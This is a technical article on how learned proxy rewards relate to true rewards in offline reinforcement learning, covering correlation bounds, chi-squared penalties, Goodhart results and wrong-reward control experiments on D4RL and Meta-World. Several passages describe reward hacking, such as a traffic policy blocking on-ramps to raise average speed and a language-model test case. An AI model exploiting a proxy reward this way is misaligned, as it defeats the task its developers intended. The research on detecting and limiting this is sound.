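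$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[W] = \sum_{s,a} \sqrt{\mu}\,W \cdot \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu}{\sqrt{\mu}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[W^2]}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu)^2}{\mu}} = \sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's transitions from the data's. It is 0 if the policy reproduces the dataset's mixture and grows quickly if the policy often does what the dataset rarely contains. If the policy does anything that the dataset never contains, the divergence is infinite. Substituting gives the bound:

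$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is the same inequality, with transitions from a "base policy" in place of the dataset. Their proof applies Cauchy-Schwarz to $\tilde Z - \rho Z$, the remainder term above.

Despite the division by $\rho$, a weaker correlation can't guarantee a larger gain, because the proxy gain is never larger than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The best guarantee available is therefore $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This factor rises with the correlation, from 0.05 at $\rho = 0.1$ to 0.30 at $\rho = 0.55$.

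### A proxy with a correlation of 0.96 that picks a worthless action

Suppose a problem has one state and three actions, and its dataset of 1,000 samples is 49.5 per cent action A, 49.5 per cent action B and 1 per cent action C. The proxy reward is accurate for A and B but far too high for C.

| Action | Share of data | Environment reward | Proxy reward | $\chi^2$ if always chosen | Proxy gain | Bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
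|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | −1.01 | −1.36 | −0.99 |
| C | 0.010 | 0 | 1.5 | 99 | 1.95 | −1.01 | −0.99 |

The correlation over the 1,000 samples is 0.956. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest proxy reward, picks C and earns 0. Choosing an action at random from the dataset would have earned 0.495.

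This is consistent with the bound. For A, the policy stays fairly close to the data, and the guaranteed gain is 0.70 standard deviations. For C, the proxy gain is twice as large, but the divergence is about a hundred times as large, and the bound allows a loss of up to 1.01. The actual loss is 0.99, nearly the worst case.

A higher correlation wouldn't necessarily produce a better policy. If C made up one sample in 10,000 and A and B shared the rest equally, the correlation would be above 0.999 and the greedy policy would still pick C. The correlation weights each action by its share of the data, so the action the policy picks can have almost no effect on the correlation.

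A useful proxy could also have this correlation. If the environment reward for C were 3.2 instead of 0, the correlation would still be 0.956, but the greedy policy's choice of C would be correct.

### The full range of outcomes

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all rewards with a given correlation. A short way to reach it is to reverse the split and write the environment reward as $\rho$ times the proxy plus a remainder. The proxy gain $g$ is known, so only the part of the policy's shift that the proxy does not explain can do unexpected harm:

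$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

For action A this raises the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.84, and for C it gives −0.99, the actual value. The same argument with a plus sign before the second term gives the best case. This version does not require a positive correlation, so it also covers proxies that lack one, such as Preference Transformer's on hopper-medium-expert.

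If the expert and mediocre halves of that dataset shared no state-action pairs, a policy that reproduced only the expert half would have a divergence of 1. Suppose two policies both have this divergence and each gains 0.5 standard deviations on its own proxy. With SARA's average correlation of 0.55, the true gain could be anywhere from −0.45 to 1.00. With Preference Transformer's −0.09, it could be anywhere from −0.91 to 0.82. These ranges overlap so much that the less correlated proxy could easily give the better policy, as it did in the reported scores.

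These figures are only illustrative, because hopper does not fit the theorem well. Its actions are continuous torques, so a deterministic policy has an infinite divergence from data in which the torques vary. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the inequality also holds for states alone if the rewards ignore the action, which is nearly true of hopper's environment reward apart from its effort penalty. The bound also limits the average reward per step but not the number of steps, so a policy could do well on every step and still have a low return because the robot falls early.

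The divergence is also hard to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's transitions from the base policy's, and derive the divergence from its output. This requires running the policy in a simulator, and on D4RL those runs would already give the policy's return. Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator was undertrained and that the resulting policies still visited states and actions the base policy never reached.

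### Reward hacking as a failure of correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to define reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy but badly on the intended task. They require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

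The greedy policy in the three-action example meets this definition because it earns 0, while the data earned 0.495. A policy that did slightly better than the data would not meet it, even if it did far worse than the best policy. Preference Transformer's reward on hopper would not qualify as a proxy in this sense, because its average correlation is negative.

In one test case, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated motorway. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among ordinary human drivers. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block the ramps, so this behaviour hardly affected the correlation.

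The other test cases were lockdown policy in a pandemic, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, as the bound suggests. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs.

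| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in all four tasks, but the gain varied a lot. On the pandemic task, the policy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and the one trained on the true reward. The results are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one requires the true reward.

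All of these policies were trained online, without the pessimism of offline algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues write that offline algorithms might be able to prevent reward hacking, but they did not test this.

### When a small reward error means a small loss

A reward model's low average error on its data, like a high correlation, does not guarantee a good policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the environment reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. In the three-action example, the mean squared error is $0.01 \times 1.5^2 = 0.0225$, or 9 per cent of the variance, so the correlation must be at least 0.91. Yet the regret, the return lost relative to the best policy, is 1, the largest possible in that problem.

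A limit on the proxy's error at every state-action pair would bound the policy's loss. If the error is never more than $c$, the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most $c$ per step and underrate the best policy by at most $c$ per step, so a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses at most $2c$ per step. A limit on the average error allows much larger errors on individual pairs. If the mean squared error is $e$, the error on a pair with share $p$ can be as large as $\sqrt{e/p}$, which for C is $\sqrt{0.0225/0.01} = 1.5$.

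For a fixed dataset that contains every action, a low enough average error guarantees the right choice. In the example, any proxy with a mean squared error below about 0.0098 must rank A above C. But this threshold shrinks with C's share of the data, so a proxy can meet any positive error limit and still prefer C if C is rare enough. If C is missing from the data, even zero error doesn't guarantee that the proxy ranks A above C.

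More labels don't remove the problem for a greedy policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features and estimated from $n$ comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model. The estimate converges to the true reward at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the measure of error gives more weight to differences between actions that the labellers compared often. For any $n$ above one, Zhu and colleagues find cases in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average.

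A pessimistic version does better. It chooses the policy using a cautious estimate of the reward, which is lower for actions with few comparisons. Its loss also falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the comparisons cover the relevant actions well enough. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that the guarantee needs a limit on the size of the learned rewards, which a neural network may not respect.

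### How far a penalty closes the gap

Pessimism can rescue the three-action example too. Some offline algorithms subtract a penalty that falls with the square root of the number of samples. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one such algorithm, called PEVI, in a small grid world. With a penalty of $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the count of each action, the scores become

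$$\text{A: } 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{495}} = 0.91, \qquad \text{C: } 1.5 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.87,$$

and B falls to −0.09. The policy now picks A and earns 1.

This success can disappear with more data. With 1,200 samples in the same proportions, C has 12 samples and a score of 0.923, against 0.918 for A, so the policy picks C again. The penalty is meant for uncertainty that shrinks as samples accumulate, but recording more unlabelled transitions doesn't reduce the proxy's error on C.

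Offline learning from preferences is often in this position because the labelled segments are a small part of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest that offline algorithms such as CQL, IQL and ATAC could supply the pessimism their theory requires. But those algorithms base their pessimism on how well the dataset covers an action, while the theory requires a penalty based on how well the comparisons cover it. Behaviour that is common in the dataset but absent from the labelled segments would receive little penalty, even if its proxy reward were very wrong.

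Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty depends on each action's share of the data instead of its count, so adding data in the same proportions doesn't weaken it. They maximise the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.15, so the objective is 0.85 for always choosing A and 0.02 for always choosing C. The best policy under this objective chooses A about 95 per cent of the time and C about 5 per cent, and it earns about 0.95.

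To set $\lambda$ this way, however, a researcher has to know the correlation, and computing it requires the environment reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method for choosing the value currently exists. With the right value, the penalty guarantees that the policy will be at least as good as the data, because reproducing the data gives a bound of 0. The penalty does not guarantee any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy has a bound above 0.

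The penalty also has to apply to the states that the policy reaches. Many algorithms only keep the policy's actions in each state close to the recorded ones, and small differences in action can add up over time. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' constructions, the policy starts in a good state and, at each step, has a small probability of moving to a bad state that it can't leave. The proxy ranks the bad state above the good one but is right elsewhere, so it correlates positively overall. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the chance of leaving the good state from 1 to 2 per cent barely changes the action probabilities, but it cuts the discounted time there by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can rule out such losses. The result matters for algorithms such as AWR, which mainly copy recorded actions with adjusted weights.

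The measure of divergence also matters. When developers train language models on human preferences, they usually penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy does something than the original model. If a policy raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

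Whether the weaker penalty is enough depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if the errors are light-tailed (very large ones are extremely rare), loosening a KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily good policies. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues report that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but warn that future ones may not be.

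### Typical cases

The worst case requires the proxy's errors to line up with the policy's departure from the data, as they do for action C. Random errors would usually line up with it only partly. If, for a given proxy, every possible remainder is as likely as its opposite, the second term in Liu and colleagues' formula averages to zero, and the expected true gain is $\rho$ times the proxy gain. Under this assumption, when two proxies give equal proxy gains, the better correlated one gives the better policy on average.

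The assumption is probably too generous to learned rewards. A model fitted to a few hundred labels is likely to make larger errors on rare behaviour than on common behaviour, and training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour has the highest proxy reward. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found across a wide range of environments and reward functions that optimising an imperfect proxy often raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. This suggests that the losses also occur outside specially constructed examples, and that stopping early can help. Karwowski derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline.

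According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), whether strong optimisation does harm can depend on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. A correlation coefficient does not measure this. Two proxies can have the same coefficient even if one makes many small errors and the other makes a few enormous ones.

For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on a test set was related to the regret of the policy trained with it, but that the relation could weaken when the test prompts differed from those used later. The bound gives a reason to expect this, since under it the usefulness of any such measurement depends on how similar the data used for it are to what the policy later does.

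These results don't show that a weakly correlated proxy must give a bad policy, since the proxy may be a shaped version of the environment reward. Even a pure-noise proxy may do little harm if the policy stays close to the data. On the average-case estimate, a policy trained on a proxy with a correlation of about zero earns about as much per step as the dataset does. That can be fairly high in a dataset like hopper-medium-expert, where half the data consists of expert recordings.

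## Training with zero, constant, random and negated rewards as a control

How well a policy does with a useless reward depends on the dataset and the algorithm. Researchers can measure this directly with a wrong-reward control. They keep the dataset, the algorithm and its settings the same, replace every reward with an uninformative or misleading one, and train a policy as usual. They then compare its return with the oracle policy's.

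If the control policy's return is close to the oracle policy's, a proxy's good score on that dataset is no evidence that the proxy is good, because a useless reward would have produced a similar score. If the control's return is far lower, a good score is much harder to reach without a reward that contains information about the task.

Researchers have used four replacements:

- *zero*: every transition receives 0;
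- *constant*: every transition receives the same number, such as the dataset's average reward;
- *random*: every transition receives its own random number, for example between 0 and 1;
- *negated*: every transition receives the environment reward with its sign reversed.

The negated reward has a correlation of −1 with the environment reward, and random rewards have a correlation of practically 0 on a large dataset. The correlation is undefined for zero and constant rewards. Training with negated or random rewards therefore shows what return an algorithm can reach on a given dataset when the proxy's correlation is −1 or 0.

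Zero and constant rewards can lead to different policies. Shin and colleagues show that AWR with zero rewards is the same as behavioural cloning, because no action looks better than another and all receive equal weight. A constant reward has the same effect if all episodes last equally long. On hopper, where a fall ends the episode, AWR with a positive constant gives more weight to actions from episodes in which the robot stays up longer, and a negative constant would do the reverse. Learned rewards can also be affected, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the Bradley-Terry loss when segments are equally long.

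### An audit of 17 D4RL datasets

Shin and colleagues were comparing methods for choosing which pairs of segments to label, and they needed datasets on which the reward mattered. They trained AWR on 17 D4RL datasets with the environment reward, with the dataset's average reward at every step, and with zeros, using three random seeds each. They summarised each dataset by a degradation percentage:

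$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, R),\, 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, R)} \times 100\%.$$

Here $G$ is the oracle policy's return, $A$ and $Z$ are the returns with average and zero rewards, and $R$ is a return that the published table labels "random". The numerator is $G$ minus the highest of the other three returns, and the denominator is $G$ minus the lowest.

On maze2d-umaze, a small maze, the oracle policy returned 104.4, compared with 56.5 for the constant reward, 55.0 for zero rewards and 49.5 for $R$. The degradation is $(104.4-56.5)/(104.4-49.5)$, or about 87 per cent (87.3 in the published table). On halfcheetah-medium, the corresponding returns were 4096.0, 3984.4, 3898.3 and −285.8, so the degradation is $(4096.0-3984.4)/(4096.0+285.8)$, or 2.5 per cent. Training on halfcheetah-medium could therefore achieve nearly all of the oracle's return without any information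 about the reward.

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20 per cent degradation and kept five datasets: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. Degradation was no higher than 1.2 per cent on any of the five hopper datasets.

They also trained policies on learned rewards for all but one of the 17 datasets, using five methods of choosing the labelled pairs. They reported these results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle policy 100. Converting the controls to the same scale shows how differently the learned rewards should be judged:

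| Dataset | Zero reward | Constant reward | Learned rewards, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 |
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | −15.9 | 44.4 to 86.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95.5 | 97.5 | 94.4 to 103.0 |
| hopper-medium | 83.4 | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 |

On hopper-medium, the policy trained with the best learned reward scored 93.6, but one trained with a constant reward scored ten points more. On maze2d-medium, the best learned reward produced a lower score, 86.4, but this is much better evidence that the reward helped, because both controls did worse than a random policy.

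The five query methods also differ more from one another on the mazes. Their scores span 32 points on maze2d-umaze and 42 on maze2d-medium, but only about 4 on hopper-medium. Three seeds per method are too few to trust the exact order.

Shin and colleagues computed these preference labels from the environment reward, but they also collected labels from six people in a small trial on maze2d-medium. The best policy trained on the pooled human labels returned 122.6, or about 87 on the same scale. Policies trained on human labels can therefore clearly outperform the controls when the dataset leaves room for improvement.

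### When the oracle policy fails

The "random" column in Shin and colleagues' table appears to give the return of an untrained random policy, not of policies trained on random rewards. Its value is −285.8 for all five halfcheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five hopper datasets, and these values are the same in the tables for three other algorithms. Policies trained on different data would be very unlikely to have identical returns. The halfcheetah value is also close to −280.18, D4RL's reference return for a random policy. Li and colleagues say the audit found that AWR can learn well from random or zero rewards, but the table seems to support this only for zero and constant rewards.

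A more serious problem is that AWR did badly on some datasets even with the environment reward. The oracle policy returned 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert and 4096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, or about 6 and 35 on D4RL's normalised scale, although the expert recordings are much better. With zero rewards, AWR returned 493.1 on the expert data, also about 6 when normalised. AWR with zero rewards should amount to behavioural cloning, but Li and colleagues' behavioural cloning scored 92.9 on the same dataset, so something other than the reward probably caused the low returns.

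The 0.0 per cent degradation published for halfcheetah-expert does not support Shin and colleagues' conclusion that expert data make a learned reward unnecessary. The oracle policy itself failed, so there was no good performance for a wrong reward to reduce. BEAR, an older algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, gives better evidence. On halfcheetah-expert, its oracle policy returned 11,329.1 and its constant-reward policy returned 11,268.9. Both are about 93 on the normalised scale, so the conclusion holds for BEAR on that dataset.

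A failed oracle policy also distorts scores for learned rewards. One query method scored 176.4 on halfcheetah-expert, on a scale that sets the oracle policy at 100. That corresponds to a return of about 1,040, or 11 on D4RL's normalised scale.

AWR may also have made hopper-medium-replay, where the degradation was 0.0 per cent, look less sensitive to the reward than it is. In the original D4RL results, AWR scored 28.4 there with the environment reward, barely above the 26.7 of Li and colleagues' behavioural cloning and far below the 101.5 of their best oracle policy. If AWR gains so little from the correct reward, a wrong reward can't lower its score much.

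The percentage is sensitive to the denominator. In an earlier version of the audit, in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) divided by the absolute value of the oracle policy's return and set the threshold at 25 per cent. On halfcheetah-random, the oracle policy's return was 11.0 and the zero-reward policy's was −48.3, which gave 539.1 per cent. The 2023 formula gives 20.0 per cent for the same returns, right at the new threshold. The two policies differ by about half a point on the normalised scale, so AWR barely learned anything on this dataset with either reward.

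Shin and colleagues' 2023 tables for the other three algorithms still use the old denominator, so their percentages aren't comparable with those for AWR. For example, BCQ, another algorithm that stays close to recorded behaviour, shows a degradation of 133.9 per cent on halfcheetah-random because its return fell from −0.6 to −1.5.

The FrankaKitchen rows cannot be checked from the published figures, which have one decimal place. Kitchen-complete has a return of 0.3 with both the environment reward and the zero reward, yet a degradation of 25.0 per cent. Rounding could explain this, because 0.34 and 0.255 both round to 0.3 and give a degradation of 25 per cent. Kitchen-mixed has a degradation of 16.7 per cent, although the return was 0.5 with the constant reward and 0.3 with the environment reward. Rounding cannot explain this, because the formula gives 0 whenever a control beats the oracle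 policy.

The maze results are the most convincing part of the audit. On maze2d-umaze, the oracle policy returned 104.2 with BCQ and the better control returned 41.8. With CQL, they returned 83.4 and 46.0. BEAR again differed, with its oracle policy on maze2d-medium returning 18.6 while a random policy returned 44.8. Whether a dataset is reward-sensitive can therefore depend on the algorithm.

### Wrong rewards with five algorithms

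Li and colleagues learned of Shin and colleagues' paper only after submitting their own, so the two groups observed the effect independently. Li's group ran a much larger experiment, training about 16,000 policies on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks, with a few further experiments on safety. Roughly 40 per cent of the policies were trained only to choose settings. The wrong rewards were zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negated environment reward. For each final result, the group trained with ten random seeds and ran every policy for 50 episodes.

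Li and colleagues chose five algorithms with different degrees of pessimism. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. PSPI resembles ATAC, but its second network estimates the policy's lowest plausible value without comparing it with the behaviour in the data. IQL and CQL are popular in practice. Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from recent history and a target return. It has no setting for pessimism, and Li and colleagues drew its target return from the best tenth of trajectories under whichever reward they were using.

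The table gives average normalised scores on three datasets. For hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, in which the robot falls, from all wrong-reward runs. They therefore also trained four of the algorithms on the true reward with those transitions removed.

| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, terminals removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
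| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| | Decision Transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
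| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| | Decision Transformer | 84.0 | – | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | PSPI | 86.7 | – | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| | Decision Transformer | 78.8 | – | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored above 90 with all three wrong rewards, higher than with the true one. It did more than imitate the data, since the recorded behaviour averages 44.3 and behavioural cloning scored 53.3. PSPI did about as well as ATAC. IQL and Decision Transformer were also insensitive to the reward, but their scores stayed within about ten points of behavioural cloning. With any of these four algorithms, even a poor proxy would be very unlikely to score much below the true reward on this dataset.

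Wrong rewards lowered scores more on hopper-medium-replay, where ATAC lost between 24 and 53 points and PSPI lost between 54 and 70. Both still did better than behavioural cloning, which scored 26.7, so part of their score didn't depend on a correct reward. Li and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity to the variety of policies in the recordings, which gives a learned policy more ways to stay within the data.

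Halfcheetah-medium-expert is reward-sensitive for ATAC, PSPI and IQL. Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so this dataset has no terminal transitions to remove. With the negated reward, all algorithms except Decision Transformer scored between 37.9 and 42.4, close to the 40.7 average of the recorded behaviour in halfcheetah-medium. Plausibly, the negated reward steered the policy towards the mediocre half of the data, and pessimism kept it from doing worse.

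On halfcheetah-medium-expert, Decision Transformer scored about 80 whatever the reward. CQL scored slightly higher with zero rewards than with the true reward, but much lower with the negated reward. Testing CQL with only zeros would therefore have made the dataset look insensitive to the reward. Shin and colleagues found a similar result with BCQ on the same dataset, where a constant reward led to a return of 11,146.9 and the environment reward to 10,905.8, both around 90 on the normalised scale.

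### Terminal transitions and tuned settings

On hopper-medium-replay, IQL's score fell from 61.0 and CQL's from 79.7 to below 20, mostly because the terminal transitions were removed. Even with the true reward, IQL scored 6.1 and CQL 4.4 without those transitions. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals.

Terminal transitions were removed for the wrong-reward runs because the algorithms treat a terminal state as one that the robot never leaves, so a policy could stay within the recorded data by falling over. The wrong-reward runs therefore differ from the original runs in both their rewards and their terminal transitions. Removing the transitions had little effect on ATAC and PSPI on most datasets, but for IQL and CQL on hopper and walker2d, the published drop in score cannot be attributed to the reward. On walker2d-medium-expert, for example,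 IQL scored 111.0 in the original run and 106.2 with zero rewards, but only 28.0 with the true reward and no terminal transitions.

Li and colleagues also chose settings separately for each dataset and reward, by running the candidates in the simulator and keeping the one with the best normalised score. This favours the controls, because it uses the environment reward to select among policies trained on a wrong reward. It also means that more than the reward can differ between runs. For CQL on halfcheetah-medium-replay, they chose a pessimism setting of 0.1 for the true reward and 100 for every wrong reward.

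The choice can make a large difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment on that dataset, CQL trained with zero rewards scored 34.2, a return of nearly 4,000. Shin and colleagues used settings suggested by CQL's author and obtained a return of −512.2 with zero rewards, which is worse than a random policy's. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but more pessimism should help when the reward contains no information.

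Some of the controls are also unstable. The PSPI setting that Li and colleagues chose for hopper-medium-expert with random rewards scored an average of 101.1 on the two seeds used to choose it and 58.8 on ten new seeds. They also repeated the CQL runs with an extra hidden layer and a slightly different policy distribution. They judged performance similar overall, but on hopper-medium-expert the score with negated rewards fell from 88.6 to 48.2. With two or three seeds, a control could easily misclassify a dataset like this.

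### Robot-arm tasks

The 15 robot-arm tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark with tasks such as pressing buttons, opening doors and inserting pegs. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. They measured how often the trained policies succeeded on 50 goals that weren't in the data.

Training with wrong rewards often worked here too. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with the true reward, 88 per cent with zeros, 83 per cent with random rewards and 92 per cent with the negated reward, compared with 58 per cent for behavioural cloning. The results for random and negated rewards are surprising because these rewards were never negative, so failed attempts, which last longer, collected more total reward than successful ones.

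IQL's success depended more on the reward in peg insertion. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts with the true reward and 11 per cent with the negated one. CQL opened a door in 82 per cent of attempts with the true reward but in no more than 12 per cent with any wrong reward. Decision Transformer always opened the door.

These results depend on a change that Li and colleagues made to the Meta-World benchmark. They ended an episode as soon as the arm reached its goal and marked the last state as terminal, while failed attempts ran for the full 500 steps. In the original benchmark, all episodes last 500 steps, and they note that such data generally lack this bias. The robustness they found may therefore not carry over to studies that use the unmodified benchmark.

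Policies trained on the true reward sometimes fail in these tasks too. In the box-closing task, ATAC succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts when trained with the true reward, 50 per cent with zero rewards and 53 per cent with negated rewards. Behavioural cloning succeeded in 57 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting or optimisation errors in cases like this, where offline reinforcement learning does worse than behavioural cloning.

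### Estimating positive data bias

Li and colleagues condense their controls into one number per dataset and algorithm, which estimates its positive data bias:

$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\big\{\hat J^\star - \min\{J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}\},\, 0\big\}}.$$

The three returns in the inner bracket come from the wrong-reward runs, and $\hat J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return. The formula gives 10 if the worst control falls short of the best return by a tenth, and infinity if it doesn't fall short at all. It uses the worst control because a strongly biased dataset should produce a good policy under any of the wrong rewards. Shin and colleagues' percentage uses the best control because a single trivial reward that matches the oracle policy is enough to undermine a test.

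The calculations in the next table use ATAC's scores and take a normalised score of 100 as the best possible return. This value fits the two D4RL datasets, hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, for which Li and colleagues report an infinite bias.

| Dataset | Worst control | Estimated positive bias | True reward | True reward minus worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-expert | 110.7 | infinite | 111.1 | 0.4 |
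| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 11.8 | 84.8 | −6.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 41.4 | 1.7 | 51.2 | 9.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 | 91.5 | 50.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

For hopper-medium, the estimate is $100/(100-91.5) \approx 11.8$. A high estimate is a clear sign that the dataset can produce good policies without a good reward.

A dataset with a low estimate may still be unsuitable for comparing proxies. Halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert both have an estimate of 1.7, but training with the correct reward raises the score by about 10 points on one and 50 on the other. Halfcheetah-random has the lowest estimate of the five, and ATAC scored 2.2 on it with every reward. The formula compares the controls with the best possible return, which the algorithm may be unable to reach from that dataset. The gap between the controls and the oracle policy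 is more useful for judging proxies.

The estimate also depends on the algorithm as much as on the dataset. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, it is 1.7 for ATAC and about 4.6 for Decision Transformer, the latter based on Decision Transformer's worst score of 78.3. Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to distinguish performance gained by maximising the reward from performance due to the data.

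### Controls for hopper-medium-expert

Li and colleagues report results for IQL on hopper-medium-expert, the same algorithm and dataset as in the opening comparison of Preference Transformer and SARA. The table lists the scores from both, along with the known correlations.

| Reward | Correlation with environment reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 1 | 109.2 |
| Environment reward, terminals removed | 1 | 77.9 |
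| SARA | 0.55 | 80.5 |
| Random | about 0 | 60.5 |
| Zero | undefined | 52.8 |
| Preference Transformer | −0.09 | 89.6 |
| Negated environment reward | −1 | 94.5 |

The negated reward scored higher than either proxy, even though its correlation with the environment reward is the lowest possible. A reward that is wrong at every step can therefore produce scores as high as Preference Transformer's 89.6 and SARA's 80.5, so neither score alone shows that the learned reward was any good.

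Training on zeros or random rewards gave much lower scores, close to behavioural cloning's 53.6, so the two proxies may still have contributed something that pure noise doesn't. But the scores come from different experiments. Li and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward, and their wrong-reward runs had no terminal transitions. A closer comparison would train IQL on a constant positive reward and keep the terminal transitions. Li and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and neither did Shin and colleagues, who didn't use IQL.

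## Why pessimistic training can succeed with a wrong reward

AWR is the easiest offline algorithm to analyse, because it only copies recorded actions and uses the reward to decide how much weight each one gets. It first fits a value function $V$ to the recorded returns, then fits the policy $\pi$:

$$V \leftarrow \arg\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lVert R_{s,a} - V(s)\rVert\big],$$

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

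Here $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$ in the dataset $D$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the better actions. If all rewards are zero, every return is 0 and so is $V$. Shin and colleagues substitute this into the second line:

$$\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0}{\beta}\right)\right] = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

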